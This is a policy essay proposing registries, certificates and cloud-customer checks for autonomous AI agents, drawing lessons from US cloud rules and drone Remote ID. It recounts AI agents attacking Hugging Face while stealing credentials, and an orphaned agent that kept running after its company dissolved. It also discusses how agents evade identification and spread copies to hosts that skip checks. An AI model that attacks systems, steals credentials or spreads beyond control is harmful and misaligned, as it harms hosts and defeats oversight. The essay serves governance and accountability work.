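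### The American rule on cloud customers

The United States came closest to a binding rule in 2024, with a proposal that covered cloud customers rather than AI agents. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 added reports on large AI training runs. On 29 January 2024, Commerce proposed a rule to carry out both orders (Crowell & Moring, *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?*, 2024).

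Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) explains that the proposed rule would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify who their foreign customers were. Including resellers would have made it harder for customers to hide behind a middleman. Commerce could have exempted some companies from the identification duty. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, it could also have blocked or put conditions on a customer's use of cloud services if it thought they might be used for a cyberattack. This power would have given Commerce a way to stop an agent, in addition to identifying the customer behind it.

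Cloud companies objected. The trade group i2Coalition argued in its *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that companies should be able to rely on what customers certify about their own AI models. This is reasonable for honest customers, since a cloud company often can't see what its customers are running, but it wouldn't expose dishonest ones.

The Commerce Department has not adopted the rule, which the AGORA database of AI policy still lists as a proposal in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. When Trump revoked Biden's order in 2025, he removed the main basis for the reports on AI training, but he left in place his own 2021 order on customer identification.

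Even a final rule would not have covered Pellwick, because the 2021 order depends on IEEPA, which deals with foreign threats, and Pellwick was an American customer. SB 1047's duties for computing clusters would have included domestic customers, but only very large ones. The cloud company already knew Pellwick's name, but it didn't know that Pellwick had been dissolved. A new law should therefore cover domestic customers and make cloud companies check regularly that each business customer is still on the company register. A monthly check could have revealed Pellwick's dissolution before the agent attacked anyone.

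Identifying customers also avoids a weakness of agent identifiers, since a host may not know it is dealing with an agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) acknowledges that businesses would find it harder to demand identifiers if they also deal with people and ordinary software, and that giving one to every program may be infeasible. A cloud company that verifies every customer doesn't have to decide whether a customer's software counts as an agent.

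### What happened with drones

*International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged in November 2025 that it was too early to tell whether identifiers for AI agents would be effective or practical at scale. Drones provide some evidence about what happens when a government requires people to identify machines that act at a distance.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires most drones in American airspace to broadcast *Remote ID*, a signal that works like a digital licence plate. It includes a serial number or temporary code, along with the locations of the drone and its control station. Pilots had to comply from September 2023, and the FAA began full enforcement in March 2024.

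About a year later, only half of commercial drone registrations (207,665 of 415,095) and under a third of recreational ones (139,166 of 456,169) listed Remote ID equipment. These figures come from *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025) by ASSURE, a group of universities that does research for the FAA. Some owners without the equipment may have been within the law, because the FAA lets people fly without it in certain approved areas. But listing the equipment doesn't prove that a drone broadcasts in flight, and the figures leave out unregistered drones.

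Sensors can't fill that gap. DroneXL (2026) reports on a later study whose receivers at 64 locations couldn't detect drones that didn't broadcast. A registry of AI agents would have the same problem, since officials could count the agents that presented certificates but would have to estimate how many didn't.

Some drone owners seem to fail to comply by mistake. In December 2025, Rupprecht Law, an aviation law practice, did an informal count of 7,459 registrations of drones from four manufacturers. About 62% appeared not to comply, because the serial number on the registration didn't match a valid Remote ID number. Jonathan Rupprecht, who did the count, thinks many owners entered the airframe's number and assumed the manufacturer had dealt with the rest. He chose the manufacturers himself, so his percentage may not apply to other drones. He proposes checking the number before approving the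 drone for use, and the same kind of check would suit agents. In ASSURE's figures, about four-fifths of the commercial drones with Remote ID had it built in, and the rest used add-on modules. Companies that sell software for building agents could similarly make registration part of the set-up, though someone who wanted an untraceable agent could remove it.

The authorities weren't ready to use the information either. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Drones* (2024) that police organisations knew little about Remote ID. The FAA had a tool for looking up registrations by January 2026, more than two years after the broadcasting requirement began, but the Justice Department chose not to connect to it. A registry of agents would be little help in an emergency if the officials handling the attack couldn't search it.

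A drone's signal can also be false. *Remote ID Spoofing-Aware Trajectory Planning for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026) warns that a malicious transmitter can broadcast invented positions. Certificates with private keys would make an agent's identity harder to fake than a drone's signal, as long as nobody steals the keys.

### Ways around the scheme

Running an open-weight model is the easiest way to avoid identification, because no company can refuse the agent's requests and whoever runs the software can edit out a built-in identifier. Identity checks therefore have to happen where the agent relies on something it can't supply for itself, such as a server, a payment or an internet connection.

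Stolen credentials are more dangerous than missing ones because they point to the wrong person. The agents that attacked Hugging Face collected credentials during the attack. If an agent stole a hospital's certificate and private key, a cloud company would see a respectable customer, and investigators might spend the first hours of an attack questioning the hospital. Security chips and short certificate lifetimes reduce this risk. But an agent that took control of the machine containing the chip could still use the chip to sign things, so the registry would also need to watch for unusual activity, such as one certificate being used in five countries at once.

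An agent can also start others. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes giving every copy and sub-agent its own identifier, and each sub-agent a verifiable link to its parent. The registry could add a rule that no sub-agent's certificate outlasts its parent's, so that revoking one certificate would also invalidate those of all its descendants. This works well for a company that uses many short-lived agents and wants to know which one did what. It works less well against an agent that is spreading on its own, because it has no reason to register its copies and would start them on hosts that don't check certificates.

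An operator could pay someone else to be the responsible person. Checking identity documents would stop people from using invented names, as First VPN Service's administrator did to rent servers, but it wouldn't stop a student from registering a stranger's agent for $100. The student would be easy to find but of little help, with no passwords to the agent and little money to compensate anyone it harmed. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) describes a set of checks called *know your agent*, which partly address this problem by establishing who can pause or revoke the agent as well as who is accountable for it. The registry should test whether the responsible person can pause the agent. It could order them, without warning, to do so within an hour, and cancel the registration if the agent kept running. An operator could still coach the student through the test, but would have to stay in contact,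 which would give investigators someone to trace.

People who want their agents to be untraceable won't register them voluntarily. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes a proposal by the law professor Kevin Werbach designed to attract everyone else. Basic registration would give an agent a unique identifier. A fuller tier would record the agent's function, responsible deployer, degree of autonomy and the data it may use, and would give the deployer legal protections in return. If most honest operators registered, an unregistered agent would stand out.

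### Death and insolvency

Identifying the responsible person at the start does not help if that person later dies and nobody takes over. The heirs may not know how to run an agent, and at first nobody may be in charge of the estate. If a person in England dies without a will, for example, the estate belongs to an official called the Public Trustee until a court appoints an administrator, but the Public Trustee has no duty to manage it.

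Under American aviation law, an aircraft's registration ends 30 days after its registered owner dies, and the family must register it under a new owner before anyone can fly it. An agent's certificate could end the same way, with hosts suspending the agent unless an heir or executor took responsibility for it within 30 days. Because some agents do useful work, such as ordering medicine for a patient, an agent might keep running during those 30 days with a low spending limit and no power to rent new machines.

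It would help if the registration named a successor who had agreed to take over and had the access needed to stop the agent. That access could be limited to a pause command, since the operator might worry that the successor would misuse it. A company could name its lawyers or its cloud provider as the successor.

Insolvency is easier in one respect, because a court often appoints someone to deal with a failed company's property. In the United States, a bankruptcy trustee can abandon property that is burdensome or worth very little, and an agent that nobody wants to buy would seem to qualify. The Supreme Court limited this power in 1986 in *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection*, a case about a trustee who had abandoned a site contaminated with toxic oil. It held 5–4 that a trustee may not abandon property in violation of a state law designed to protect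 public health or safety from an identified hazard.

A state could use that ruling by outlawing leaving an agent running without a responsible person. A trustee would then have to stop the agent or transfer it before abandoning the software. Many small companies dissolve without bankruptcy, so the state should also refuse to complete a dissolution until the directors confirm that they have shut down or transferred every registered agent. Under that rule, Pellwick's directors would have had to act while somebody still had the passwords. A director could lie, but directors are more likely to forget, and a question on the dissolution form would help remind them.

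### Privacy and anonymity

Some people have good reasons to use an agent anonymously, such as a dissident publishing articles or a victim of domestic violence looking for a new home. Leading suppliers of identity software nonetheless treat "no anonymous agents" as a basic requirement, according to *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026). Hackers could steal a register that linked every agent to a person, and governments could use it to watch their critics. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds that attackers could use identifiers to single out particular agents and their users.

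South Korea's experience supports these objections. From 2007, the country required people to verify their identities before posting on large websites. In 2011, hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users of two popular services. The Constitutional Court struck the requirement down in 2012, partly because it had not clearly reduced illegal posts.

Supporters of agent registration reply that a business can check an agent's certificate without learning who is behind the agent. *How to Count AIs* compares this to a credit card. The shop learns that the card is valid, but the bank does not disclose who holds it unless legal process compels it to. Remote ID works similarly. Anyone nearby can receive a drone's serial number, but only the FAA and authorised officials can match it to a name.

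This protects people from shops and strangers but not from whoever keeps the register. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* proposes a further safeguard, split-knowledge binding, for a national identity system in China. It divides a secret so that no single party holds all of it. One office might know which person has a certain code and another which agent uses that code, so officials would need both to identify the person behind an agent. The safeguard depends on the two offices being independent, because a government that controls both can combine their information whenever it likes.

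The best way to protect anonymity is to require identification less often. *IDs for AI Systems* argues that identifiers are most warranted where an AI system could have a large effect, such as by making financial transactions or contacting real people. Renting servers should require identification because an agent needs them to survive and spread, but publishing an article should not, since it does little to keep an agent running and anonymity matters most there.

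### Knowing who is responsible and stopping the agent

Even a perfect register would not by itself stop an agent. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an identifier could have let Hugging Face learn several days earlier whom to call. OpenAI would still have had to find the agents and shut them down, and an operator that had lost control of its agents might be unable to do that.

Identifying drones is also separate from stopping them. More than a million were on the FAA's register by December 2024, yet authorities still struggled to tell harmless flights from dangerous ones, according to Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026). State and local police needed a separate law, the SAFER SKIES Act, before they could disable or seize a threatening drone. They could not use the new power until federal agencies issued detailed rules in July 2026,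 according to Mondaq's *Latest FCC, DOJ, DHS Actions On Drones Indicate An Increased Focus* (2026).

A legislature could require hosts to suspend any agent whose certificate had expired or been revoked. Hosts would have to act even without an emergency order, a foreign connection or evidence of a crime, which would close much of the gap in American law for a domestic agent on an uncooperative company's servers. It would also make the registry a tempting target, because a hacker who revoked a million certificates could halt a million agents at once, including ones that hospitals rely on. Hosts should therefore keep a suspended agent's files so they can restart it, and the registry should require a second official's approval to revoke certificates in bulk.

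Under these rules, Pellwick's agent would have lost its US cloud account within about a month of the company's dissolution. The foreign host could ignore the registry as it ignores foreign courts, and the decentralised market might never require a certificate. The agent could keep running in both places, but it could no longer rent replacements from any host that checked for a certificate.
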